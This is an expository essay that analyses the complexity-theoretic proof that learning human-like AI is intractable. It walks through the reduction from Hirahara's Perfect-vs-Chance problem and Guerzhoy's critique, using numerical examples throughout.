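The input is an integer k and a way of sampling from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is one bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In Case 1, some efficient program P of size at most k satisfies Pr[P(x) = y] = 1. In Case 2, every program P of size at most k satisfies Pr[P(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

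In case 1, a small, fast program predicts every label. In case 2, no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip, however long it runs. A source that labels each string by whether it contains an odd number of ones belongs to case 1, provided k is large enough to fit a short counting loop. A source that tosses a fair coin for each label belongs to case 2. So does a source that follows a definite rule, if no program of at most k bits can predict its labels noticeably better than a coin flip.

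The promise excludes everything between these two cases. If the best small program for a source is right 75 per cent of the time, for example, a method for Perfect-vs-Chance may give any answer. The two cases would be easy to tell apart if someone supplied the perfect program, because a few dozen samples would confirm it. But the samples come without a program, and there may be almost 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates.

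The δ in case 2 is a fixed number that controls how close the bound is to one half. It is unrelated to δ(n), the probability with which Dr. Ingenia must succeed. For strings of 1,000 bits, δ = 0.5 allows a small program an advantage over chance of about one in three billion, and δ = 0.1 allows one in 10¹⁵¹. With δ = 0.9 the bound is 75 per cent, well above chance, and it approaches one half only for enormous n. The problem is hard for every choice of δ, so the proof can use a small one.

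*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) represents "a way of sampling" as a logical circuit that turns random input bits into a pair (x, y). The circuit has a definite length, so we can ask whether a method runs in time polynomial in that length. Anyone who has the circuit can generate fresh samples by running it on new random bits.

Van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. This is normal for a reduction, which only requires that the older problem be hard and that the learner be able to take its data as input.

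### The reduction

Suppose M is a learner that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Whenever a suitable program exists, M finds one with probability at least δ(n), and that program beats chance by at least ε(n). The procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance takes a source D and a number k and works as follows.

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the labels 0 and 1 as the only two behaviours. Set the size limit K equal to k.
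2. Run M on samples from D, and keep the program that it returns.
3. Draw new samples from D, and count how often the program's answer matches the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, with new samples each time, and pick the program with the best score.
5. If the best score is clearly above one half, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

When one of two behaviours is appropriate, the chance level |Bₛ|/|B| is 1/2, so M must return programs that are right with probability at least 1/2 + ε(n).

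Suppose case 1 holds. Then a perfect program of size at most k exists, so M's guarantee applies. In at least a fraction δ(n) of its runs, M returns something at least slightly better than guessing, though not necessarily the perfect program. With enough runs, at least one output is very likely to be that good, and with enough tests, its score is very likely to reflect this.

In case 2, no program of size at most k beats one half by ε(n), so M's guarantee doesn't apply, and M may return useless output or fail to stop. The procedure can cut off any run that exceeds M's polynomial time limit. Any program M returns within the size limit will be right about half the time, and the tests will almost certainly show that.

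The promise in Perfect-vs-Chance is that either case 1 or case 2 holds. One small program that is right 55 per cent of the time rules out case 2, so case 1 must hold and a perfect program exists. Without the promise, a score of 55 per cent would give little reason to think so. The proof can therefore get a contradiction from a learner that is barely better than chance.

The tests in step 3 need new samples because a program can fit old ones by luck. Suppose the labels are coin flips and M has seen 20 of them. Each program has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20, so among a billion different programs, about a thousand will. M might return one of these, which would be right only half the time on new samples.

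The two problems treat labels slightly differently. In AI-by-Learning, a program can disagree with a sample and still be right. In case 1, every disagreement is an error because each string has only one possible label. In case 2, a coin-flipping source may give the same string both labels, which AI-by-Learning doesn't allow because at least one behaviour must be inappropriate. This doesn't affect the proof, because the procedure doesn't rely on M in case 2.

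### A numerical example

According to the proof sketch, a "large enough (yet polynomial)" number of runs and tests is sufficient. To see how many that is, suppose M succeeds in one run out of ten, so δ(n) = 0.1, and a successful run gives a program that is right 55 per cent of the time, so ε(n) = 0.05.

A single run fails with probability 0.9. If the runs are independent, 44 runs all fail with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097. So in case 1, 44 runs have at least a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one good program.

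The procedure then has to distinguish a program that is right 55 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time. The natural dividing line is the midpoint, 52.5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a program scores at least a above its true success rate in t independent tests is at most e^(−2a²t). The same limit applies to scores at least a below the true rate. Here a is 0.025, the distance from either rate to the dividing line. With 6,712 tests, the limit is about 0.00023 for one program. The chance of misjudging any of 44 programs is at most 44 times that, or about 1 per cent.

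The procedure therefore answers "case 1" if any of the 44 programs gets at least 3,524 of its 6,712 tests right. On average, a coin-flipping program would get 3,356 right, and a good one about 3,692.

In case 1, the answer is wrong only if every run fails or a good program happens to score below the line when tested. The first has a probability of at most 0.97 per cent and the second about 0.02 per cent. M may also return mediocre programs, with success rates of 51 or 53 per cent, but these can't make the answer wrong, because a program that scores above the line leads to the answer "case 1", which is correct.

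In case 2, the answer is wrong only if some program gets 3,524 right by luck, which has a probability of at most about 1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and the real risk is closer to one in a thousand. The tiny advantage that case 2 allows is negligible at these settings if n is 1,000 and δ is 0.5 or less.

Altogether, the procedure runs M 44 times and uses about 295,000 test samples. It errs less than about 1% of the time, far below the one-third limit for bounded-error randomised algorithms.

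### Does the procedure stay polynomial?

The requirements of AI-by-Learning can be much weaker than 0.1 and 0.05, in which case the procedure needs more runs and tests. About 4.6/δ(n) runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one good output. For r runs, about (2/ε(n)²) × ln(100r) tests per run keep the chance of any misjudgement at 1 per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n². For strings of 100 bits, the procedure needs about 46,000 runs with three billion tests each. At a billion tests a second, the testing takes 39 hours. For strings of 1,000 bits, it takes about 5,800 years. The total number of tests grows only slightly faster than n⁶, which still counts as polynomial, and that is enough for the contradiction. If M succeeded only once in 2ⁿ runs, however, the procedure would need about 2ⁿ runs and there would be no contradiction. The theorem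 therefore requires a non-negligible success probability.

The dividing line must also lie above the best score possible in case 2. With a margin of 1/n², the strings must be a little over 300 bits long for this to hold if δ = 0.5, but ten bits are enough if δ = 0.1. In either case it holds for all large n, as the definition of a polynomial-time reduction requires.

### The contradiction

Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard using a randomized reduction. The reduction turns an instance of any problem in NP, such as a logical formula that may or may not be satisfiable, into a source D and a number k. With high probability, case 1 holds if the answer to the original instance is yes, and case 2 holds if it is no.

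Given M, one could therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable by turning it into a source, running the procedure and reading off the answer. If the first step went wrong at most 10 per cent of the time and the second at most 1 per cent, the result would be right at least 89 per cent of the time. The same method would work for every problem in NP, so all of NP would be in BPP. Assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, M therefore doesn't exist.

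The proof relies only on M's inputs, outputs, running time and success rate, not on how M works internally, so the theorem can cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

Very little of this is specific to AI. Hirahara notes that his decision problem reduces to the usual problem of finding a good program, as long as the programs run in polynomial time, and concludes that this kind of learning is NP-hard. The Ingenia theorem applies the same step to a learner that rarely succeeds and, when it does, only slightly beats chance. This works because the accuracy of small programs in his case 2 is so close to one half. He knew of no earlier hardness result with such a small advantage.

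### What the steps require

Step 3 needs programs that run in polynomial time, since the procedure can't score a program that takes too long to run. The definition of AI-by-Learning makes this restriction optional, but the reduction requires it. Stopping slow programs after a fixed time wouldn't help, because M might return a good but slow program in case 1. The procedure would then reject it and wrongly answer "case 2".

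Learning would be easy without limits on the returned program's speed and length. Dr. Ingenia could return a program that contains all her samples and an instruction to try every program of up to K bits and use the one that fits them best. She could write it in moments, and with enough samples its answers would be very good. All the work of learning would then happen when someone runs the program.

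The procedure must also check the length of each program and discard any longer than k. AI-by-Learning already excludes longer programs, but in case 2 no permitted program is a solution, so M may return anything. Hirahara points out that for his sources, it is easy to find *some* rule that fits the data. This is an odd-or-even rule of the kind that solving linear equations finds when the samples are clean. Writing out such a rule takes one bit per position, or about 1,000 bits for strings of 1,000 bits.

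Suppose k is 300 and case 2 holds. If M returned the 1,000-bit rule, it would pass every test, and without a size check the procedure would wrongly answer "case 1". The hard part of Hirahara's problem is deciding whether a rule like this has a shorter form that fits within k. In his version of case 2, even programs somewhat longer than k do no better than chance, so the proof would still work for a learner that went slightly over its limit. It doesn't cover a learner that may write programs of any polynomial length.

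Setting K equal to k raises a further difficulty because Perfect-vs-Chance measures the length of general programs, whereas van Rooij and colleagues also allow weaker languages, such as logical circuits. As Hirahara notes, programs can describe a rule more compactly than circuits can. For example, a short loop can check whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit for the same task needs 999 two-input gates, and listing each gate's inputs takes about 22,000 bits.

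If M outputs circuits and k is 300, there may be no circuit within the limit even in case 1, and the procedure would then wrongly return "case 2". The reduction as sketched therefore works for languages that are about as compact as general programs. For other languages, the reduction would have to start from a problem that measures size in the same language. Hirahara's paper also contains a hardness result for learning small circuits, which would be a natural starting point when M outputs circuits.

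Finally, M has to work on the source in the Perfect-vs-Chance instance, which has nothing to do with people. If M worked only on human behaviour, it might fail in case 1, and the procedure would again wrongly answer "case 2". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, quotes the paper's appendix, where the learner succeeds "regardless of the distribution", and accepts that the proof can work on that reading. The main dispute is whether the theorem is then still about human behaviour.

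This requirement also makes the low standard much harder to meet than it looks. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that if a method can do slightly better than chance on every distribution, one can use it to build a method that is almost always right. His technique, boosting, runs the weak method repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the samples that the earlier programs got wrong, and then combines all the programs' answers by vote. The combined program may exceed K, so boosting doesn't turn M into a learner that meets a stricter standard within the same size limit, but it shows that a small advantage on every source is a far stronger demand than a small advantage on one. For example, a program that always answers "I don't know" can have a small advantage on human data, but combining copies of it by vote won't improve its score.

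## Where does the hardness come from?

The reduction shows only that AI-by-Learning is at least as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance. The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from a theorem that Hirahara posted on 24 August 2022, which answered a question about small programs that had been open for about three decades.

### Hirahara's theorem

Hirahara proves that it is NP-hard to tell apart two cases close to those of Perfect-vs-Chance. The yes case is case 1, where some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label. The no case is stricter than case 2, because the near-chance bound on accuracy applies to every program of up to k·n^ε bits, where n is the length of the strings. Any source that meets this stricter condition also falls under case 2, so Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard too.

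The factor n^ε is the gap in size between the two cases, and the proof would still work if Dr. Ingenia exceeded her size limit by this factor. The exponent is ε = 1/(log log n)^O(1), where O(1) is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the factor would be 8 for strings of 1,000 bits and about 25 for strings of a million bits. With a constant of 2, it would be about 2 at both lengths. Because the exponent shrinks as n grows, the factor eventually falls below every fixed power of n, even the hundredth root.

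In Hirahara's problem, the solver gets the circuit that generates the data and can inspect it as well as run it. The theorem therefore covers methods that can see exactly how the data are produced, whereas Dr. Ingenia sees only samples.

### Ko's question

In a 1991 paper, Ker-I Ko studied how hard it is to learn efficient programs by framing the question as a yes-or-no problem called MINLT. Given a list of labelled strings, a time limit and a size limit, the problem is to decide whether some program within both limits labels every string correctly. MINLT belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed program efficiently by running it on each string, stopping it at the time limit and comparing the labels.

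Hirahara's theorem implies that MINLT is hard because drawing samples turns a source into a list. Suppose the size limit is 300 bits and the list has 320 samples. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ programs within the limit. In the yes case, one of them certainly matches the whole list. In the no case, each has a chance of about 1 in 2³²⁰ of matching it, so the chance that any of them does is about one in 500,000.

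Most earlier proofs that learning is NP-hard relied on restricting the form of the learner's answer. In 1988, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that it is hard to learn a rule made of three ANDs joined by OR if the answer must have the same form. The same rules are easy to learn if the answer may consist of ORs joined by AND. Hirahara notes that hardness is more difficult to prove when richer answers are allowed. Programs are the richest kind, since they can express any rule that another format can, with at most a constant number of extra bits. In Ko's problem, the answer is a program restricted only in length and running time.

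Ko also showed that the most common kind of proof in complexity theory cannot establish that MINLT is NP-hard. Such proofs still work if every program gains access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions in one step. Ko constructed an oracle that makes MINLT easy while leaving other problems in NP hard, so with that oracle MINLT would not be NP-hard. He wrote that the complexity of MINLT "appears very difficult to classify precisely".

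Hirahara extends this obstacle to randomised reductions. One part of his oracle stores the answers to MINLT. The other contains a few secret strings at positions that efficient algorithms are unlikely to query, so a string is quick to check but slow to find. The strings are few enough for a short program to list, which keeps the stored answers useful.

His own proof avoids the obstacle because it starts from a hardness result about ordinary logical formulas. In a world with an oracle, a problem in NP may involve questions to the oracle that no ordinary formula can express, so the first step of the proof would fail there.

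### The proof in outline

Hirahara starts with formulas that contain only AND and OR. Making every variable true always satisfies such a formula, so the question is how few true variables are enough. In an August 2022 talk, Hirahara gave the example "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)", for which making x₁ true is enough. Earlier researchers had proved that even estimating the smallest number to within a factor of the same form as n^ε is NP-hard.

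The next step is to treat the variables as people and split a secret bit b among them. In the example, a coin toss gives a bit r, and r′ is the bit for which r + r′ = b, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Person 1 receives both bits, person 2 receives r, and person 3 receives r′. Person 1 can recover the secret alone, and persons 2 and 3 can recover it together. Person 2 alone learns nothing about b, because r is only the result of a coin toss. Cryptographers know how to split a secret for every formula of this kind, so that a group can recover it exactly when making its members' variables true satisfies the formula.

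Each person also gets a long random key, which encrypts that person's share. To encrypt one bit of the share, the scheme draws a fresh random string as long as the key and adds the string's bits at the positions where the key has a 1 to the share bit, modulo 2. With the key 1011 and the fresh string 1101, the selected bits add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, so a share bit of 1 is encrypted as 1. The sample contains the fresh string and the encrypted bit.

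A labelled sample then consists of everyone's encrypted shares, with the secret as the label. The secret and the fresh strings change from sample to sample, while the keys stay the same. A program that contains a key can read the matching share, and to predict the labels it needs the keys of a group that can recover the secret. The shortest perfect program is therefore about as long as the keys of the smallest such group, plus some instructions. If each key is 1,000 bits long, the example formula needs one key, or 1,000 bits, while "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" would need all three, or 3,000 bits.

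The difficult part is proving that no short program can succeed without the keys. Random keys are almost certainly incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the keys can print them. Hirahara shows that if a program helps to distinguish someone's encrypted share from random noise, one can rebuild that person's key from the program and a short hint. The program must therefore contain most of the key's information. If the keys are long enough for the hints to be negligible, a program two and a half times as long as one key can contain at most two keys. If no two people can recover the secret together, the program can do no better than chance.

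Because this argument counts bits of information rather than steps of computation, the "no" case holds even for programs with unlimited time. The argument also needs random keys, so the reduction is randomised and has a small chance of producing keys that are compressible.

### What the result assumes

Together, the reduction and Hirahara's theorem show that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning unless NP is contained in BPP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe it is not, but nobody has proved this. The claim by van Rooij and colleagues that no tractable method "exists or can exist" rests on the assumption that they are right.

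The condition involves BPP because the argument uses randomness twice. Hirahara's translation draws random keys, and the procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance draws random samples, so even a deterministic learner would yield only a randomised algorithm for NP. Making the Ingenia theorem unconditional would therefore take a proof that P = BPP as well as a proof that P ≠ NP. P = BPP means that random choices never make an intractable yes-or-no problem tractable, and most theorists expect it to hold.

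The assumption rules out running times such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, but not a method that takes n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n and far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Concluding that learning takes exponential time would require a stronger conjecture.

### Finding a rule is easy

In the yes case, the perfect program computes a linear function over GF(2). This means it adds chosen bits of the input, using arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. The labels follow such a rule because decrypting the shares and combining them require only addition.

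Rules of this kind are easy to find from clean samples. Suppose the strings have three bits, and the samples are 100 with label 1, 110 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. A linear rule has the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where each a is 1 if the rule uses that bit and 0 if it doesn't. Each sample gives one equation:

- 100 → 1 gives a₁ = 1.
- 110 → 1 gives a₁ + a₂ = 1, so a₂ = 0.
- 111 → 0 gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so a₃ = 1.

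The rule is x₁ + x₃. It also predicts the label of every other string, for example 1 for 001 and 0 for 101. If the rule didn't have to be linear, 32 rules would fit the same three samples.

Gaussian elimination is the general method for solving such equations, and it remains fast for long strings. With about 70,000 samples of 1,000-bit strings, there is a 99 per cent chance that every linear rule that fits the samples is right at least 99 per cent of the time. Solving 70,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns takes about 70 billion steps, or a little over a minute at a billion steps a second. Hirahara remarks that the hard part is compressing such a rule into a small program.

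Engineers normally train neural networks with gradient-based methods, which adjust the network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, rather than with Gaussian elimination. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, describes a proof that gradient-based learning cannot find hidden rules of this kind in polynomial time. An engineer who used only these methods could therefore fail on Hirahara's sources no matter how much memory she had. But that is a limitation of one family of methods, and Dr. Ingenia may also use elimination.

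### What the size limit does

In the example with three people, much depends on the limit. Suppose each key has 1,000 bits and each share has two bits, with padding where necessary. Each encrypted bit comes with a fresh string of 1,000 bits, so each person's encrypted share takes up 2,002 bits and the whole string has 6,006. Suppose also that the instructions for decrypting and adding fit into 400 bits.

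If the size limit is 1,500 bits, a program has room for only one key, so Dr. Ingenia must find a single person who can recover the secret, if there is one. With three people, she can try each in turn. With 100 people and room for 30 keys, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ groups to try. By Hirahara's theorem, no efficient method can avoid this kind of search in general unless NP is contained in BPP.

If the limit is 6,500 bits, the search is unnecessary. Dr. Ingenia collects samples, runs Gaussian elimination and returns the rule as a list of 6,006 zeros and ones, with instructions for adding up the chosen bits. This works no matter which people can recover the secret, because everyone together always can, so the labels follow a linear rule even in the no case. There, the labels are unpredictable only for programs that are too short to contain enough keys.

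The Ingenia theorem's hard instances stop being hard if the program may be somewhat longer than n bits. An engineer can then efficiently find a program that is almost always right on these sources, so the hardness comes from K, the limit on program length. This is an inference from Hirahara's remark, and neither Hirahara's paper nor Guerzhoy's critique draws it.

Knowing how the source works would not remove the hardness either, because the difficulty on these sources is one of compression. In Hirahara's construction, the keys are written into the circuit that generates the data, so anyone who has the circuit can copy them all into a perfect program without learning from samples. Finding a program within the size limit is still NP-hard, because one has to work out which keys to omit.

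The appendix of Hirahara's paper contains a simpler and older result that follows the same pattern. Suppose a club has n members and several committees, and someone wants the smallest set of members that includes at least one person from every committee. This is a standard NP-hard problem. To turn it into a learning problem, represent each committee as a string of n bits marking its members, with label 1, and give the string of all zeros label 0. The circuit "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ" fits all these samples with only n − 1 gates, so anyone can write it down without looking at the data, but it is hard to find out whether a circuit with fewer gates would also fit.

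In the same paper, Hirahara proves a theorem about circuits that uses size limits far larger than n. But its strings are so short that a learner can list all of them in the time allowed, which is polynomial in 2ⁿ. Without the size limit, the learner could store a table of answers.

### Can Dr. Ingenia buy her way out?

Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to raise K by buying more memory. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, because one small purchase would solve her problem on any of the hard sources described above.

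The memory involved is small by the standards of present AI. If a situation is a page of text, n is 24,000, and a linear rule takes about three kilobytes. Van Rooij and colleagues mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. Ten million parameters at 16 bits each take up 160 million bits, over 6,000 times as much as the rule.

The proof also requires K to be close to the length of the shortest suitable program. In the yes case, Hirahara sets the limit only slightly above the length of the keys that a perfect program needs, and the problem is known to remain hard only if the learner's program exceeds this limit by at most a factor of n^ε. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour has no reason to work within such a tight limit, because if the shortest program for some human capacity had a billion bits, a program with a trillion would still be a success.

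The best defence of the proof relies on the paper's point that a learning method has to keep working as K grows. No amount of extra memory makes the general problem tractable, because each time Dr. Ingenia buys more, she faces a new instance of AI-by-Learning, and there are hard sources for the new limit too. If the new limit is a million bits, for example, Gaussian elimination again returns a rule that is too long for a source with strings of ten million bits.

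This reply is correct, and the theorem still holds as a statement about all limits and all sources. But the reply depends on switching to a source with longer strings each time Dr. Ingenia buys more memory. She wants to learn human behaviour, and the people she observes don't produce longer strings because she has more memory. If she has chosen to describe situations in 24,000 bits, that length stays the same. For any one source from Hirahara's construction, about n bits of memory are enough.

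AI-by-Learning requires only appropriate behaviour, so under the paper's definition, a program that behaves appropriately is no less human-like because a shorter one exists. One could still defend a tight limit for its own sake. A cognitive scientist may reasonably prefer a short program to a long one because it is more likely to explain something. Memory is also always finite, though n bits is not much memory.

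Elimination fails on noisy data, which is what real engineers have. That is a good reason to think that some realistic learning problems are hard, but it doesn't defend the proof, in which Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and fails because of the size limit.

Learning may still be hard when K is large. Other sources may be hard for improper learning, in which the output may be any efficient program and need not be short. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), Valiant observed in 1984 that such hardness follows from cryptographic assumptions. Those assumptions are stronger than the one about NP and BPP, so an argument based on them would lose the Ingenia theorem's main technical attraction, that it assumes so little. Hirahara's method does not extend easily in that direction. By his calculation, widening the gap from n^ε to 1.01n would settle a major open question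 about whether problems in NP that are hard in the worst case must also be hard on average.

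## Is the proof about human behaviour or about any data at all?

The hard sources in Hirahara's construction produce encrypted bits, and nobody has suggested that people behave like that. Guerzhoy's central objection rests on this mismatch. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D for two different things, and that their conclusion about human-like AI depends on treating them as the same. This objection would apply even if the proof didn't need a size limit.

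### Two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues first describe D in Dr. Ingenia's task as the distribution of things that humans do in various situations. In the formal statement, she receives "a way of sampling from a distribution D", and the definition no longer mentions humans. The proof needs this broader meaning because it starts from "an arbitrary instance" of Perfect-vs-Chance, and the learner M receives that instance's source as if it were a record of human behaviour.

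M might fail on such a source even if it works well on people. Guerzhoy thinks any learner that succeeds on human data is likely to have this limitation, because human data have a lot of structure it can exploit. If the situations are photographs, small patches form edges and edges form the outlines of objects. If the behaviours are chess moves, they follow the rules of chess. A source in which players move their rooks diagonally is easy to sample from, but an engineer can rule it out before seeing any data.

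Structure in the data doesn't guarantee that learning is easy, though. One could take ordinary photographs, label each by whether the last bits of certain secret pixels contain an odd number of ones, and then flip one label in ten. The photographs would keep their natural structure, but predicting the labels would probably be as hard as the noisy odd-or-even problem that cryptographers rely on. Guerzhoy objects that the proof never uses any fact about human behaviour, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

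If D is human behaviour, the name AI-by-Learning is accurate, but nobody has shown that a learner for it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If D is arbitrary, the reduction works, but the problem is then the general one of learning a function from examples. Its hardness shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which Guerzhoy describes as well known since Valiant's work in 1984.

The mathematics is a little stronger than that last remark suggests, because Hirahara's theorem needs a weaker assumption than Valiant's observation did. But the weaker assumption doesn't make the result any more specific to human beings.

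### Every learner fails somewhere

The two readings differ in the order of "every" and "some" and in what each covers. Here, a learner *fails* on a distribution if a good enough program exists within the size limit but the learner doesn't find one with the required probability.

Claim A is that for every efficient learner M, there is some samplable distribution D on which M fails. Claim B is that every efficient learner fails on the human distribution.

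In logical notation, claim A is ∀M ∃D Fails(M, D), which means that for every M there is a D on which M fails. Claim B is ∀M Fails(M, H), which means that every M fails on H, the human distribution.

The reduction and Hirahara's theorem together establish claim A, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. Claim B is that no efficient method can learn to behave like a human. If H is samplable, B implies A, because every efficient learner would then fail on H. But A doesn't imply B, because every efficient learner could fail on some distribution while one of them still succeeds on H.

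A small invented example shows how A can be true while B is false.

| | Human behaviour | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Learner 2 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Learner 3 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Every row contains a failure, as claim A requires. Claim B would require every learner to fail in the first column, but two of the three succeed there. Different learners can fail on different sources, and the proof shows only that each learner must fail on some source, without identifying which one.

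Taken literally, claim B is false on the paper's own assumptions, which include that human behaviour comes from some algorithm. Let P be a program for that algorithm, and consider a method that prints P whatever samples it receives. This method takes a fixed amount of time and succeeds on human data whenever P fits within the size limit. Nobody can use it, because nobody knows what P is, but its existence contradicts the paper's conclusion that no tractable method "exists or can exist". Guerzhoy makes a related remark about learning in general, that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

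In complexity theory, intractability is a property of a family of questions, all of which a single method must be able to answer. No single chess position or logical formula is intractable, because a method could have the answer written into it. A meaningful hardness result about learning therefore has to cover a family of distributions, and much of the dispute is about which family is relevant to Dr. Ingenia.

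### Photographs and brightness

Guerzhoy also offers a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that reasoning must be faulty because it leads to a plainly false conclusion. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers have sorted into categories. The situations become photographs, the behaviours become category names, and D becomes the distribution of photographs and their labels. Every step of the proof still goes through, and the conclusion is that learning to classify these photographs is intractable.

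In 2012, however, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first guess was right on more than 60 per cent of test photographs, while a random guess would be right one time in a thousand. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this network in their paper as an example of how large AI models can be.

The substitution is closer to the original topic than it may appear. People checked ImageNet's labels, so each photograph and its label also record what someone did when shown a picture. This is a very narrow kind of human behaviour, but a learner predicted it far better than chance.

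Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably answer that naming photographs from a fixed list isn't a human capacity in their sense. They apply the theorem to single capacities such as perception, but only because they consider these domain-general and open to an unlimited range of situations. But the proof doesn't use either property. The sources in Perfect-vs-Chance have just two labels, and only the length of the strings grows.

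Another drawback of ImageNet as an example is that it is a finite collection, whereas "intractable" describes how running time grows as inputs get longer. Sorting images by average brightness avoids this problem because the task makes sense for images of any size. It is also easy enough to check by hand.

Suppose the label is 1 if an image's average brightness exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. A learner that doesn't know the threshold can compute the average for each sample and pick a value between the brightest image labelled 0 and the darkest image labelled 1. This value causes many errors only if no sample falls near the true threshold. With 1,000 samples, there is a more than 99.99 per cent chance that the resulting program labels at least 99 per cent of new images correctly. The time needed to average an image grows only in proportion to its size.

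If this learner is used as M in the proof, the first step is to give it a source from Perfect-vs-Chance, such as Hirahara's encrypted shares. M measures the "brightness" of each string, which is the proportion of ones in it. That proportion is about the same whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, so M's program scores about 50 per cent on new samples. The procedure then answers "case 2", even when a perfect program exists.

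There is no contradiction here, because nobody assumed that M would work on encrypted shares. The brightness learner solves its own task but doesn't help decide Perfect-vs-Chance. The same could be true of a learner that worked only on human behaviour. Guerzhoy presents his ImageNet reductio as a way of seeing that the proof is incorrect. It refutes the step from claim A to a conclusion about one particular source, but not claim A itself.

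### Easy instances of a hard problem

A problem can be NP-hard even if a large family of its instances is easy. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-hard, but its 2-SAT instances can be solved in polynomial time.

A 2-SAT formula is a series of clauses joined by AND, each containing at most two variables joined by OR. The clause "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. A computer can follow these implications from variable to variable. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, assuming "true" leads to "false" and assuming "false" leads to "true".

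In the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)", y must be true. If y were false, the first clause would make x true, and the second would then make y true, a contradiction. Since y is true, the third clause makes z true, and these values satisfy the formula. If we add the clause "(not y or not z)", z must also be false, so no solution remains. With a million clauses, a computer needs only a few million steps of this kind.

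Learning from human behaviour could be easy even if learning from arbitrary samplable sources is NP-hard. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete in general, but 2-SAT formulas, which have two variables per clause, are easy to solve. A company that only has 2-SAT formulas has no reason to worry that the general problem is hard.

The analogy doesn't show that learning from human behaviour *is* easy. If clauses may contain three variables instead of two, the problem becomes NP-complete again, so a small change in the family can make an easy problem hard. To find out whether a family is easy or hard, one has to study that family. Hardness carries over from a special case to the general problem that includes it, but not the other way round.

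Complexity theory can help show the practical limits of learning from a particular source of data when someone has connected that source to a hard problem. For example, if a source's labels depend on a well-encrypted secret, engineers will fail to learn them in practice as well as in theory. Nobody has yet made such a connection for human behaviour. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because the theory's results mainly concern deterministic and "fully general solutions". The objection about generality applies to the Ingenia theorem, but the one about determinism doesn't, since the theorem also covers methods that use randomness.

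### Is the idealised task a lower bound?

Van Rooij and colleagues answer complaints that their model is unrealistic by arguing that its idealisations can only make the task easier. They therefore consider the complexity of Dr. Ingenia's task "a gross underestimation" of what a real engineer faces.

The idealisations make the task easier in some ways, but requiring success on every distribution may make it harder, and the paper doesn't show that the task is easier overall. An idealised problem gives a lower bound on the real problem's difficulty only if a method for the real problem would also solve the idealised one. A method that learns from human data doesn't have to work on other data, so it might not solve AI-by-Learning.

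The brightness task shows how much this matters. In one version, a careless clerk mislabels one in ten images, and the customer wants a program that is right on 95 per cent of new images. This is still easy. The learner takes 10,000 samples, sorts them by average brightness, tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The clerk's mistakes are spread evenly, so they don't favour any wrong threshold, and the program is almost certain to meet the customer's standard.

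Now idealise this task in the way that van Rooij and colleagues idealise theirs:

- Remove the clerk's mistakes, so that the data are clean.
- Ask only for a program that beats a coin flip by 1/n², where n is the number of bits in an image.
- Let the learner succeed in only one run out of n².
- Allow the data to come from any samplable source, with any size limit.

These changes produce AI-by-Learning with two behaviours, which is NP-hard. The first three made the task easier, but the fourth turned a simple programming exercise into an intractable problem. The idealised task therefore doesn't set a lower bound on the difficulty of the messy one. It might still set one for learning human behaviour, but the idealisations alone can't establish that.

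### Samplable sources

A defender of the proof could also reply that the theorem applies only when the distribution D is samplable. Human behaviour presumably meets that condition, so the theorem is closer to the human case than "arbitrary data" implies.

The restriction to samplable distributions excludes very little. Fortnow notes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that they are a far wider class than computable distributions, for which one can also calculate the probabilities. For example, a source could set each variable in a logical formula to true or false by tossing a coin, then report whether the formula comes out true. Anyone can draw samples from this source quickly. But the probability of the report "true" is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an efficient way of calculating it would settle every instance of an NP-complete problem.

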